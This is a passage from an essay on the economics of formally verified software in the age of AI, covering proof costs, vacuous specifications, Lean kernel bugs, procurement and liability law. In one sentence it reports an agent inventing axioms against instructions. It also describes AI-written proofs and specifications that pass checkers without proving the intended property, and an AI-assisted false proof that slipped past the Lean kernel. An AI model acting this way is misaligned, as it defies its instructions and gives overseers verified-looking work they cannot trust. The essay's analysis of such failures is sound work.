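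A growing share of the work is writing the specification, and each project reduced that work in a different way. Sun and colleagues took the contracts as given. At secunet, the agents wrote the specifications and a person reviewed them, which is how the FrodoKEM mistake got through. Anthropic and Theorem reused harnesses. In its earlier project *lf-lean*, Theorem translated programs from one proof language to another and treated each original program as the specification of its translation. Specifying programs this way takes almost no work, but the translation inherits any mistake in the original.

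### The base case with cheap proofs

The base case, which only just breaks even, looks very different if F, the cost of verification, falls to a twentieth or a hundredth.

| F | Proof, per buyer | Left side, with g at $1,000 | Right side | Fewest buyers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 million | $4,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 | 1,000 |
| $200,000 | $200 | $1,200 | $5,000 | 50 |
| $40,000 | $40 | $1,040 | $5,000 | 10 |

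A hundredth is optimistic but not absurd. That budget would pay for 50 days of expert time, half of what DeepMind's team spent on Signal, but it would also have to cover computing. The exact factor matters little, because going from a twentieth to a hundredth saves each buyer only another $160.

The number of buyers needed falls much further, so even a market as small as that for Honeywell's SCOMP, which had fewer than 30 buyers, could now be enough. A proof also becomes worth buying after cheaper precautions. In the earlier example, fuzzing and auditing left each buyer with a $2,000 risk, which is too little to justify a proof at $5,000 but enough at $1,040. If AI bug-finders reduced that risk to $1,000, the proof would again cost slightly more than it was worth.

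Almost all of the remaining cost is now g, the value buyers lose because the software is slower, weaker or later. Even a free proof would not make up for that $1,000 loss unless a failure cost at least $200,000. A small firm facing a typical incident would gain only about $38 from the proof.

For such buyers, it matters a lot whether the maker proves existing code or writes something new. If the proof covers a program they already use, as with curve25519-dalek, g can be zero. With 1,000 buyers, each then pays $40 for a benefit of $38, and with 1,059 the product breaks even. Cheap proof of existing software could therefore reach ordinary customers for whom a newly written verified product would still be a bad deal.

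### Cheaper unverified software

The same AI systems make unverified software cheaper and quicker to produce. In *To save software engineering from LLMs, we need a mainstream verifiable language*, Hansen (2026) complains that engineers are now repeating their old, careless practices faster with language models. Keles guesses that AI may have multiplied the amount of software in the world by ten and the amount of "formally verified" software by a thousand, though verified software started from almost nothing.

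A faster rival can raise g while F falls. Suppose a verified product always runs a month behind because people need that long to write and check each new specification. If the rival releases one improvement a month, worth $1,000 to a buyer, g is $1,000. If AI lets the rival release five a month, each worth as much, g rises to $5,000 and the left side to $5,040, which cancels the effect of a hundredfold fall in the price of proof.

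This depends on the delay staying at a month. If the verified product also reaches buyers five times sooner, g does not change. Proofs no longer take long (CryptoProver's took 11.4 hours), so the delay now depends mostly on people. Products whose specification stays the same between versions, such as ciphers and compression programs, should have little trouble keeping up, but a product that gains features every week needs new specifications just as often.

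Supporters of the lean-zip project claim that a proof can make development faster. According to Lean, the AI translated zlib from C, the translation passed the test suite, and its round-trip theorem covers every compression level. Suppose an agent is trying to speed up the search for repeated strings, which such programs use to save space. In an unverified program, a clever change might corrupt one file in a billion, and engineers often leave code like this alone. In lean-zip, the agent can try bolder changes because the checker will reject any version that could lose data. A speed test then shows whether the change was worthwhile.

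The argument is sound for the code the theorem covers. Agents still have to repair the proof after each change, but attempts cost only a few dollars each, so they can make many. SampCert had already shown that verified code can be fast. But an agent could still break the unproved header-reading code while speeding it up, and the checker would not detect the error. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reported a crash in that code.

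Verified replacements such as lean-zip now have to compete with verified originals as well as unverified ones. OpenNET reports that Anthropic used Claude to prove that the Linux kernel's version of zlib follows the published standard for the format. Unlike lean-zip's round-trip theorem, this proof shows that the code conforms to the format other software expects, and it covers code that Linux users already have.

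Kleppmann's point about review suggests that proof could also save time by reducing how much code people have to read. If a team reads 200 lines of AI-written code an hour, 10,000 lines take 50 hours, while the 1% that DeepMind's method left for people would take half an hour. Switching to proof could therefore speed up releases at a company that now reviews all its code, but it would save no time at one that reviews none, and that may be the company whose release speed competitors have to match.

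### Who is paying

The projects by DeepMind, Anthropic and Theorem, and Secunet show what proofs can now cost, but they don't show that customers want them. Signal's staff commented on DeepMind's method, and Signal's technology chief, Ehren Kret, praised it, but Schock describes AlphaProof Code as a research result, not a product. Anthropic and Theorem chose the 123 libraries themselves. Secunet sells security products, but it calls several of its verified programs prototypes.

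There is better evidence of demand where a bug immediately costs the owner money. Category's *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a payment network's rule that every accepted transaction must be able to cover its fee. The rule is easy to get wrong because some accounts are allowed to spend from their reserves. In July 2025, before agents were much help, Category paid for four person-weeks of proof by hand. It would now expect agents to do more than 95% of that work. A company that was willing to pay for proof by hand is likely to buy more proofs now that they cost less.

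Security auditors are also adding proofs to their services. Least Authority's *The Growing Use of Formal Verification in Software Security Audits* (2026) links the trend to more capable AI tools. Zellic, another audit firm, is building its x86 method for repeated use. Both firms have a reason to overstate demand, but they are spending their own money because they expect clients to pay. Audits are a natural place to sell proofs because the client has already decided to pay for assurance and has hired someone who can read the theorem.

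Some companies value a proof attempt more for the bugs it finds than for the proof. Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding agent, had a model describe one of the company's software kits in Lean and got 16 sets of corrections from a couple of short requests. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real but point out that the exercise did not establish whether the code was correct. They add that a formal description is useful even without a proof, because testers can check the program's behaviour against it. A company can get these benefits cheaply and still sell an unverified product.

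Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, argues that demand for verification will grow because, once everyone can write programs very quickly, companies can gain an advantage only by making them more reliable. This assumes that customers notice reliability, but the maker of high-assurance systems that spoke to Galois had not found that they do. Hansen doubts that demand will grow, because even if models could write every proof, engineers would first have to know that provable code is possible and feel comfortable asking for it.

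## What the word "verified" tells a buyer, 2026

A customer who asks for a proof must also judge whether it proves anything useful. The label "formally verified" used to help somewhat. Trivial theorems were always easy to prove, but few people could write a machine-checked proof of any kind, and those who could had reputations to protect. Keles recalls that people who heard that CompCert or seL4 was verified assumed the theorem was substantial. Other experts had also reviewed those proofs and built on them. Now anyone with a coding agent can have it prove a theorem about a program and label the product "verified".

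A proof only partly solves the lemons problem. A buyer can run the checker instead of trusting the seller, but must still decide whether the theorem rules out any failure that matters, and using the product won't settle that. If a proof removes a 1% risk of failure over the product's life, as in the base case, 99 out of 100 buyers would have had no failure without it either, so they learn nothing about the proof from using the product. Economists call a product whose quality buyers cannot judge even after using it a *credence good*.

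### A sorting routine that need not sort

Suppose a company sells a routine for sorting numbers, with a proof that the output always has the same length as the input. Given 3, 1, 2, the routine should return 1, 2, 3, but returning the list unchanged would also meet the specification. The company can strengthen the specification, though it has to be careful.

| What the proof guarantees about the output | A wrong output it allows for 3, 1, 2 |
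|---|---|
| As many numbers as the input | 3, 1, 2 |
| As many numbers as the input, and none smaller than the one before it | 0, 0, 0 |
| The same numbers as the input, each appearing equally often, and none smaller than the one before it | None |

Without the words "each appearing equally often", a sorting routine could turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 1, 3 and still meet the specification. Even with those words, the specification has no time limit, so a routine that took a week would satisfy it.

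A proof checker would accept a proof of any of the three, and the company could truthfully call all three products formally verified. A programmer can spot the difference here in a minute, but it is much harder to spot in a specification for payroll software.

### Accepted proofs with little to prove

In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) measured how far a checker's acceptance can fall short of a useful guarantee. They built VCG, a system at Emergence AI that writes verified code. A single model, Claude Opus 4.7, wrote all the code in the study.

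Verification can fail in three ways. The checker may reject the proof, it may accept a proof that has no link to a specification, or the specification may leave out what the user wanted. For example, a specification for finding the largest number in a list might require only that the answer be 0 or more. A program that returned 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 would satisfy it.

The researchers reran a 2025 method by Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula to look for missing links. In this method, an AI model solves a small programming exercise in Dafny, Dafny checks the solution, and software translates it into Python. The model made ten attempts at each exercise in three collections.

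| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Accepted by Dafny | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Share of accepted programs with any condition on the result | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Share of accepted programs with a condition that names part of the specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

The study's headline compares 99.1% with 1.9%. The 1.9% is about 31 of the 1,625 accepted HumanEval programs, each of which had at least one condition on its result that mentioned a rule or function from a separate specification file. This test checks only whether a condition contains such a reference, so it can be wrong in both directions. A program that doubles a number might have the condition "the result is twice x", which is a complete specification but would fail because it names no rule. A condition that named a rule true of every number would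 pass, even though it rules out no numbers. Vempaty and colleagues warn that a missing reference does not make a proof empty.

The row above is easier to interpret. On HumanEval, 94.7% of the accepted programs had no condition on the result. Dafny had checked things like whether the program would finish, but had not proved a general rule about its answers. However, the example program in the prompt had no such condition either, so the model may have copied its form. The study shows that a 99% verification rate can come with almost no proof about results, but we can't infer from it how many commercial proofs also omit conditions on the result.

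Emergence AI's *VCG* describes an audit before launch in which about 27% of the components that Dafny had accepted had no link to their specification. The company then made the system reject such components automatically.

Vempaty and colleagues next tested VCG on two collections of Rust exercises, using only programs in which every component had passed Dafny and the new check. In one collection, 124 of 1,080 programs (11.5%) failed hidden tests, and in the other, 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) did. Faulty translation or faulty tests may explain some of these failures. For the second collection, they also turned each specification into a small program and checked whether it accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones. Only 535 of the 1,545 programs with complete proofs, just over a third, passed the hidden tests, this check and the benchmark's other checks.

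Emergence AI also compared VCG with asking the same model once for ordinary Python. On three test suites, VCG's programs passed 14 to 16 percentage points less often, even counting cases where VCG failed to complete a proof and returned unproved code with a warning. On the Rust exercises, the gap was 3 to 5 points.

The company blames specifications that did not match what the exercises asked for. It also suspects that the model had seen some exercises in training, which would help it more when it answered directly. The gap shrank by 9.4 points on hard problems published after mid-2024. Whatever the cause, the system with proofs would have given a customer more wrong programs for these exercises. Δp in the break-even condition was negative, so a buyer would have been worse off with that system even if the proofs were free.

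### How AI-written specifications go wrong

If 3^x = 5, then multiplying by 9 gives 3^(x+2) = 45. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which an AI translator had to write a deliberately false version of this step in Lean, with 51 in place of 45. The translator declared x to be a whole number. No whole-number power of 3 equals 5, so the assumption that 3^x = 5 became contradictory and the false statement became provable. Likewise, if a product's specification makes contradictory assumptions about its inputs, its proof covers no inputs.

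A less drastic mistake excludes only some valid inputs. One task in *VERINA* (2025), a benchmark for verified programming in Lean, allowed a number k to be as large as the number of distinct items in a list, but the model's specification required k to be smaller. A program could meet that specification and still fail whenever k equaled the number of distinct items.

The proof may also be about a different program. Tolmach and Klaus cite an experiment in which researchers asked Claude to describe how etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several computers, makes the copies agree. Claude returned essentially the textbook description of the published method that etcd uses. The description passed every check but had little to do with etcd's own code. Across leading models, such descriptions scored nearly 100% for correct syntax and about 46% for agreement with the real program.

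*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) studies the same problem in mathematics. According to Tolmach and Klaus, the paper's agent got 89.5% of graduate-level statements to compile in Lean, but only 60.5% had the intended meaning. Using another AI system as a reviewer helps only partly. In a study of specifications for Rust programs, AI judges missed a quarter of the faults.

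These results support Tolmach and Klaus's view that specifications are now the bottleneck. Their employer sells verification, so it benefits if customers believe that specifications need experts. But other groups ran the tests, and Emergence AI reached a similar conclusion about its own product.

### The Navier–Stokes translation

A product's description can go beyond what its theorem proves. A dispute over such a gap arose in mathematics in the autumn of 2026, after OpenAI proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. OpenAI published a paper for mathematicians and a proof in Lean. Writing and checking the Lean version took 17 hours using GPT-6 Astra, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*.

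Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argue that the Lean proof does not show that the paper's reasoning is right. In a small opening example, they gave a chatbot a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, with a wrong proof that factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². (At x = 0 this gives −1, but the expression equals 1.) When they asked the chatbot to write the argument in Lean, it used the correct factorisation, (x + 1)(x − 1)². Lean accepted this proof, so the statement was certain even though the original argument was wrong.

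They then found differences between OpenAI's two versions, the paper and the Lean proof. One result in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a solution using m + 4 derivatives of the input. The corresponding Lean results need m + 5, so they prove slightly less than the paper states. Elsewhere, the Lean proof reaches a different bound by a different argument.

Quanta Magazine reports that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result, and The Next Web points out that nobody has to take OpenAI's word for the mathematics. Bastounis and colleagues agree that Lean establishes the theorem, and they do not claim to have found an error in the paper. They object to treating the check as a review of the paper.

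Buyers usually read a product's brochure, which may claim more than was proved. For example, a brochure for an insulin pump might promise a safe dose for every patient when the theorem covers only patients who weigh more than 40 kilograms. The brochure would then be false even though the proof was correct. A buyer who needs only the theorem can ignore this difference, just as a user of lean-zip need not care how its proof works.

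Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no AI translator can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing, a task harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. The result concerns a translator that must handle every possible text, so it is less worrying for a product. A company with a one-page specification can ask its engineers what an ambiguous sentence means.

One of their examples points to a practical trap. Lean's function for the smallest number in a set of whole numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. A specification might require a pump to wait "the smallest safe number of minutes" before the next dose. If no waiting time were safe, the formal version would require the pump to give the dose at once.

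Experts have caught some mistranslations quickly. In the spring of 2026, Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean. In its paper, Meta counted 56% of the target statements in one of the books as done, but a reader who went through that book could not find a single statement without a fatal error. Meta had checked the translations for accuracy, but mostly with other AI systems.

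### Rerunning the check

A careful buyer can find out what "verified" covers by reading the theorem that was proved, though this may take longer than expected. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, looks at the 290 OpenAI mathematics papers that came with Lean code. In about 38 of them, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did. In another project, the theorem is short but depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the blogger had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

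Running the checker can also require a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked the blogger to examine its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the blogger's computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic had to lend a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

The checker may be faulty too. The bug that Trail of Bits exploited was outside Lean's kernel, the core program that has to accept every proof. In July 2026 the kernel itself accepted a false one. Ramana Kumar had published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance. (The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number, halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1.)

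The forum user skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes an explanation by Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect. In one kind of nested definition, the kernel dropped certain unused parameters before checking them, so a proof could hide nonsense in them. Kiran Gopinathan reported a shorter false proof on 28 July, and Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour later.

The developers recommend a tool called comparator for proofs from untrusted sources, but Lean (2026) acknowledges that the bug worked even with comparator. An independent checker, nanoda, did not have the same bug, but Kumar's file also got past a week-old copy of nanoda because of an unrelated bug that had just been fixed. Kumar believes this was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

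Lean's developers describe another kernel bug, fixed in August, that let through a false proof that nanoda also accepted. They believe a third checker, lean4lean, does not have that bug, although it did have the one from July. If so, running up-to-date copies of all three would have caught both false proofs, but running Lean's kernel with only one of the others would have missed one.

Nobody is likely to trigger the July bug by accident, because Lean's ordinary front end rejects the bad definition and someone would have to send it directly to the kernel. An AI agent might do so, given that CryptoProver's agent invented axioms against instructions. AI also helps find such bugs. Lean (2026) credits GPT-5.6 Sol with helping Patrick Hulin discover another kernel fault that month. These faults are less serious for buyers than a poor specification. Buyers can update the checker and rerun the same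 proof, but an update won't help if the theorem covers only the length of a list and they need it to cover sorting.

### Naming the property

Keles wants people to name the properties proved about a particular program instead of talking about "formally verified software." Each announcement would also list what the proof assumes and leaves out. An invented label for an insulin pump might look like this:

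| | |
|---|---|
| Proved | The controller never orders more than 5 units of insulin in any hour |
| Assumed | The clock keeps time, and the motor delivers what the controller orders |
| Not covered | Whether a dose suits the patient |

Some developers already do something similar. Keles mentions that Google DeepMind published limitations with its Signal proof, and that Anthropic and Theorem did the same with their proofs about open-source libraries. But these were research announcements for a technical audience, and a company with a weak theorem has less reason to point out the weakness.

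The buyer of a verified product also still has to judge whether 5 units is a sensible limit. Keles finds a bug report easier to trust than a claim of verification, because a person can understand from the report what went wrong. Some parts of a product also have no definite property to verify. Keles compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat, for which there are guidelines and preferences but no formula.

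### Cheap proofs and doubtful buyers

With proofs at a hundredth of their old price, the base case had a cost of $1,040 per buyer and a benefit of $5,000, assuming buyers believed they would get the full benefit. Suppose they learn that only one in five products sold as "verified" has a specification worth having, and they can't tell which ones do. Then q is 0.2, and the benefit they expect is 0.2 × $5,000 = $1,000. That is $40 less than the cost, so the verified product loses even if its own specification is excellent.

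The table gives the lowest value of q at which buyers would still accept each product.

| Product | Cost per buyer | Lowest q |
|---|---|---|
| New software, proof at $4 million | $5,000 | 1 |
| New software, proof at $40,000 | $1,040 | 0.208 |
| Software the buyer already uses, proof at $40,000 | $40 | 0.008 |

Cheaper proofs therefore mean that a verified product needs much less trust from buyers. They hurt the product only if they also lead to so many meaningless "verified" labels that q falls further than the price. Proofs about software that people already use are the least exposed to this risk. Buyers who believed in just 1% of such a proof's benefit would still expect $50 of value for $40.

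### Testing a specification

Each percentage point of q is worth $50 to a buyer in the base case, or $50,000 across all 1,000 buyers. Hiring an expert for 25 days to audit the specification would cost $20,000, or $20 per buyer. The product would then sell once q reached 0.212. Buyers would have to trust the auditor, but an honest audit should raise q well above 0.212 for a good product and lower it to zero for an empty one.

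Buyers can test a specification without knowing any logic. They write down some inputs with right and wrong answers, and an engineer checks which answers the specification accepts. If it accepts 0, 0, 0 as the sorted version of 3, 1, 2, it is too weak. Vempaty and colleagues did roughly this with their second collection of Rust programs.

An auditor can also break the program on purpose and check whether the proof still succeeds. If the auditor deletes the step in a sorting routine that swaps two numbers, a proof about the length of the list will still succeed, which shows that the proof never depended on sorting. Secunet's proofs about SSH succeeded with two items in the wrong order, so this test could have exposed the gap before anyone ran the program with OpenSSH.

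*Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification* presents a way to get similar information without altering the program. The software records which parts of the code and specification a Dafny proof depends on. If the proof doesn't depend on a line of code, the specification does not constrain that line. The method can also detect contradictory assumptions, such as that 3^x = 5 for some whole number x. It gave useful warnings on a large collection of real Dafny programs in a reasonable amount of computing time.

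To check the proof itself, the auditor can list its axioms and run several checkers on it. To help choose checkers, the auditor can use the Lean Kernel Arena, which tests each one on valid and invalid proofs and ranks them first by how few invalid proofs they accept.

None of these methods will reliably find a specification that is precise but wrong. Suppose someone types the pump's limit into the specification as 50 units instead of 5, and the program enforces it. If the auditor changes the program's limit to 60, the proof will fail, as it would with a correct specification. A doctor would notice the mistake at once, but a proof engineer might not.

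Shared specifications would let more products benefit from that doctor's time. Mathematicians already work this way with Mathlib, Lean's main library, whose definitions human experts have checked carefully. Published standards for ciphers serve a similar purpose. If ten competing products, each with 1,000 buyers, used the same specification, a $20,000 audit of it would cost each buyer $2. A mistake in the specification would affect all ten products, and Bastounis and colleagues see the same danger in Mathlib. But ten companies and their customers would have a reason to look for mistakes. Buyers could also compare the products on price and speed, because all ten proofs would guarantee the same thing.

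## Procurement rules, liability and subsidies, 2021–2026

In the base case, if the proof costs $40,000 and buyers believe in only a fifth of the verified product's benefit, the product falls $40 short of breaking even. Governments can close that gap in several ways, each of which changes a different term of the break-even condition.

| Policy | Term that changes | Cost per buyer | Benefit the buyer expects |
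|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | – | $1,040 | $1,000 |
| A purchasing rule brings in another 1,000 buyers | n doubles | $1,020 | $1,000 |
| A subsidy pays for the whole proof | F falls to 0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| The law makes buyers bear the whole loss from a failure | b rises from 0.5 to 1 | $1,040 | $2,000 |
| An official certificate convinces buyers of half the benefit | q rises from 0.2 to 0.5 | $1,040, plus the certificate | $2,500 |

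Adding buyers or making proofs free hardly helps now, because the proof is only $40 of each buyer's cost. The rest is g, which neither policy changes. Adding buyers made more sense when a proof cost $4 million, because doubling their number would have saved each of them $2,000.

### Certificates and government contracts

The Common Criteria scheme, which replaced the Orange Book, has seven levels of assurance. Up to level 5, a maker needs no formal model or proof. Level 6 requires a formal model of the security policy. Level 7 adds formal descriptions of what the product does and how it is designed, with proofs that these agree with the policy and each other. Even at level 7, the maker may explain informally how the design matches the code, much as for class A1 in the Orange Book. According to seL4's guide to certification, the kernel's proofs go further, down to the machine code, but the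 scheme has no higher level for products with such proofs. A proof also helps with only one of the scheme's six groups of requirements. The others include testing, support after release and resistance to attack.

American purchasing moved away from the high levels around 2010. The National Information Assurance Partnership, the government office that runs the scheme in the United States, stopped asking makers to aim for a level and began writing a profile for each kind of product, such as firewalls, with a fixed set of tests. It wanted evaluations to finish while the product was still on sale and to give the same result in every laboratory. In 2014 the participating countries also agreed to recognise each other's certificates only up to level 2, unless the product followed a shared profile. A maker that paid for level 7 in one country could therefore expect little credit for it in another.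 A firewall maker that proves its code correct now takes the same tests as its rivals and gets the same certificate, so the certificate does not raise q.

The car industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, recommends but does not require formal verification for its two highest classes of risk. Its definition of formal verification is also loose enough to include testing a program against a formally written specification. QNX, which has no proof like seL4's, runs in more than 275 million cars, according to a conference abstract in seL4 (2026).

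American rules for ordinary software covered how companies developed it rather than the product itself. After attackers hid malicious code in an update to SolarWinds' network software, an executive order in May 2021 led to a rule requiring companies that sell software to the government to attest to certain secure development practices. MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements* dates the rule to September 2022 and the White House's approval of a standard form to March 2024. Companies could sign the same form whether or not they had formally verified their software.

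The requirement ended on 23 January 2026. Vought's *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026) called it "unproven and burdensome" and told each agency to set its own requirements. The administration had already withdrawn a plan to write the form into federal purchasing regulations, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026). Steve Lipner, who cancelled Digital's VAX kernel in 1990, now runs SAFECode, an industry group for software security. In *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, he wrote that the form was not especially burdensome and that its main fault was covering too few practices. He added that any company with a mature security programme would almost certainly follow those practices anyway. If so, the form can have changed little at such companies.

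Agencies may still use the form or ask for a list of a program's components. Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026) predicts that this freedom will create more uncertainty for sellers. An agency can now ask for a proof, but a maker that supplies one may find that the next agency requires something else.

In February 2024 the White House recommended formal methods in a report on software security. SoS-VO's *Back to the Building Blocks*, which shares the report's title, lists its three approaches: programming languages that prevent memory errors, chips designed for memory safety, and formal methods. White House (2024) also asked researchers for better ways to measure software security, which would help buyers estimate Δp. The report did not require any agency to buy formally verified software.

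The Senate Armed Services Committee, in its report on the 2026 defence bill, directed the Pentagon to plan how to move formal methods from DARPA's research into the production of real systems. *Provable Security* (Shull, 2026) describes the work on that plan, including a proposal for five "ratcheting levels" of evidence that a contract could require.

| Level | What the contractor would deliver |
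|---|---|
| 1 | A description of the system's architecture, extracted automatically |
| 2 | Automated descriptions of all valid inputs at every interface |
| 3 | A certificate of memory safety for each module and for the whole system |
| 4 | Models and proofs of stated properties |
| 5 | Specifications of functional correctness, with proofs of security against defined threats |

A project can start with the cheaper levels and stop when the next one would cost more than the need justifies, which no manufacturer aiming for an A1 rating could do. A contractor can also get most of the way to level 3 by writing in Rust, a language whose compiler rejects most memory errors. Speed also matters because more than 80 military programmes now follow rules that require working software at least once a year. In May 2026 the levels were still a proposal, and Shull was asking companies how the government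 should describe the requirements and tell whether the work had succeeded. The Pentagon counts more than 20 transfers of DARPA's technology to its programmes. In 2025 it assessed one product and found benefits for cost, quality and schedule, but Shull gives no figures for them.

Contractors have little reason to pay for higher levels of verification themselves. Richards, in *Formal Methods at Scale*, explains that the government pays to develop a weapon and then lets the manufacturer sell it at a reasonable profit, so the manufacturer gains from a better method only during development. Richards estimates that fixing a flaw in a system already in use costs 300 to 1,000 times as much as fixing it at the earliest stage, but much of the saving from an early fix goes to the government. Nobody can measure that saving, because an engineer who removes a flaw early never learns what it would have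 cost. To get the benefit, the government has to pay for the proof as part of the contract or let it replace other work. Richards recommends pilot projects and certification rules that accept formal evidence.

No government appears to require proofs for AI products. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but leaves open how makers show this. In aviation, the G-34 committee is writing guidance for certifying machine learning on aircraft. One of its members, Darren Cofer, helped write DO-333, which lets aircraft makers count proofs in place of some tests. The Pentagon's levels would apply to AI-written code as they do to any other code, but a program that reads chest X-rays could not reach level 5 for that task.

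### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU regulates what companies may sell to anyone, not just to governments. Its Cyber Resilience Act, in force since December 2024, sets security requirements for products with digital elements, from connected toys to password managers. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. The main requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act does not cover medical devices such as insulin pumps and X-ray software, because they have their own regulations.

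A maker can show that it complies by following a *harmonised standard*, which creates a legal presumption that the product meets the requirements the standard covers. Sorena's *Harmonised standards and common specifications* explains that these standards are voluntary and that a maker can document compliance by other technical means. Any maker could in principle offer a proof instead, but most will prefer the standard because the authorities have agreed in advance to accept it.

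June Andronick, who heads the seL4 Foundation and the verification company Proofcraft, found that the planned standard for operating systems did not mention formal verification. A maker that had proved its kernel correct would still have had to check it for memory errors with an ordinary analysis tool or write it in a memory-safe language. Andronick proposed three additions, covering functional correctness, protection of data from unauthorised changes, and protection of data from unauthorised reading. The drafting group accepted all three, according to the foundation.

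ETSI's draft *Essential cybersecurity requirements for operating systems* (April 2026) contains a pass-or-fail test for a proof. The maker must use a sound tool to prove that all security-relevant parts of the code match a formal specification. It must also list the assumptions in enough detail for someone to check them on the real product. The product fails if the specification is not "a complete abstract description of the product", which would exclude the sorting routine whose theorem covered only the length of the list. This is a better definition of "verified" than most buyers could write themselves.

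The alternative to formal verification is much easier to meet. A maker can run a static analysis tool, which searches the code for likely memory errors without executing it. Even if the tool gives 50 warnings, the product passes as long as the maker has documented the remaining risk of each one. A maker fails the formal verification test if it has proved everything except one small feature. It also fails if it has proved only that its system never misuses memory, even though the alternative is meant to prevent memory errors.

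The proof also replaces less work than it could. The draft has 16 product profiles, two of which require no specific measures. The other 14 accept either static analysis or proof. However, 11 of those 14, including the ones for phones, laptops and servers, also require the maker to choose one of these:

- run tests that exercise at least 95% of the program's statements while watching for memory errors
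- test the extreme values of every risky input
- write the product in a memory-safe language

A fully proved kernel written in C would still need the tests, because a proof does not count as any of them. A maker that already runs a static analysis tool would therefore save very little by switching to proof, unlike Intel and Airbus.

The standard is not yet in use. A later version, ETSI's *Cybersecurity requirements for operating systems* (2026), was open for public comment from 26 August to 25 October. According to cyberresilienceact.eu's *What the 17 draft CRA product standards require* (2026), 17 drafts for different kinds of product were waiting for a formal vote on 11 November, and none yet gave a presumption of conformity. Most products fall outside these 17 categories and will rely on general standards that are still in development.

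The Act may encourage formal verification more indirectly than directly, by requiring makers to supply security updates. A company whose control system has a safety certificate cannot freely change the software, since each change may require a new evaluation. ABB, which makes such systems for power grids and transport, has experimented with using seL4 to isolate the certified functions from the rest of the software. Its engineers could then update the other software without affecting the certified functions. The buyer pays for a verified barrier because it makes updates cheaper, and that saving is easier to measure than the benefit of preventing attacks.

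### Who pays when the software fails

In the table at the start of this section, the buyer bears the whole loss, as a hospital would if it had to compensate its patients in full. The effect is larger if the buyer bears half the loss and the law puts the other half on the maker, because the maker knows how good its own specification is. The buyer still expects to save only $1,000 on its half, but the maker saves the full $5,000 on the other, so the proof is worth $6,000 to them together.

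The EU's new Product Liability Directive shifts some losses to makers. It covers software, including AI, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the maker was careless. A maker therefore cannot avoid liability by offering a formal proof as evidence that it was careful.

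A proof could still help establish what caused an injury. Suppose a patient receives an overdose from an insulin pump whose controller provably never orders more than 5 units in any hour. If the pump delivered 10 units in an hour, the proof would be evidence that the fault lay in the motor or in one of the proof's assumptions. This might clear a company that supplied only the controller's software, but not the pump's manufacturer, which is also responsible for the motor. If the pump delivered 4 units and that was too much for a small child, the pump may have been defective even though the theorem held.

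Courts can also presume a defect, for example when a product breaks a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. A proof that the product meets the requirement would help the maker avoid this presumption. The maker may have to disclose evidence, and a court can require it to be easy to understand. A short theorem with a list of assumptions might meet that standard, but a 600,000-line proof would not. The list could also help the patient's lawyers. If it includes the assumption that the clock keeps time, they will ask how the maker checked the clock.

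Cheap proofs may eventually make it harder for makers that do not use them to defend against liability claims. In most cases, a maker can avoid liability by showing that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This is difficult to show if an AI agent could have found the bug for $500. But the directive does not let a court call a product defective merely because a better one exists, so the existence of a verified rival would not be enough by itself to prove an unverified product defective. How courts will apply either rule to proofs is uncertain because the directive has not yet taken effect.

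The directive does not cover many of the losses in the base case. It compensates people only for death, injury, damage to private property and the destruction or corruption of private data. A company that loses business because its accounting software fails gets nothing, and neither does a patient whose records leak, unless the leak causes one of the listed kinds of harm. For most business software, b will therefore stay the same. The directive also exempts free software that people develop or supply outside a business. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for its defects, so it has a reason to care whether a free library such as zlib has been proved correct.

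Makers can accept liability without waiting for a law. Murray reports in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify* that the economist Christian Catalini predicts a shift to "liability as a service", in which companies make money by guaranteeing what their AI systems produce. Suppose a proof lowers the chance of failure from 1.2% to 0.2%, and the maker promises to refund the buyer's $500,000 share of the loss. The promise costs the maker $1,000 per buyer on average, while a rival without a proof would have to set aside $6,000. The buyer has to believe that the maker will pay, but does not have to understand the theorem. Small makers would need an insurer to back the promise, and the insurer would need someone who can read the specification.

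### Paying for tools and proofs

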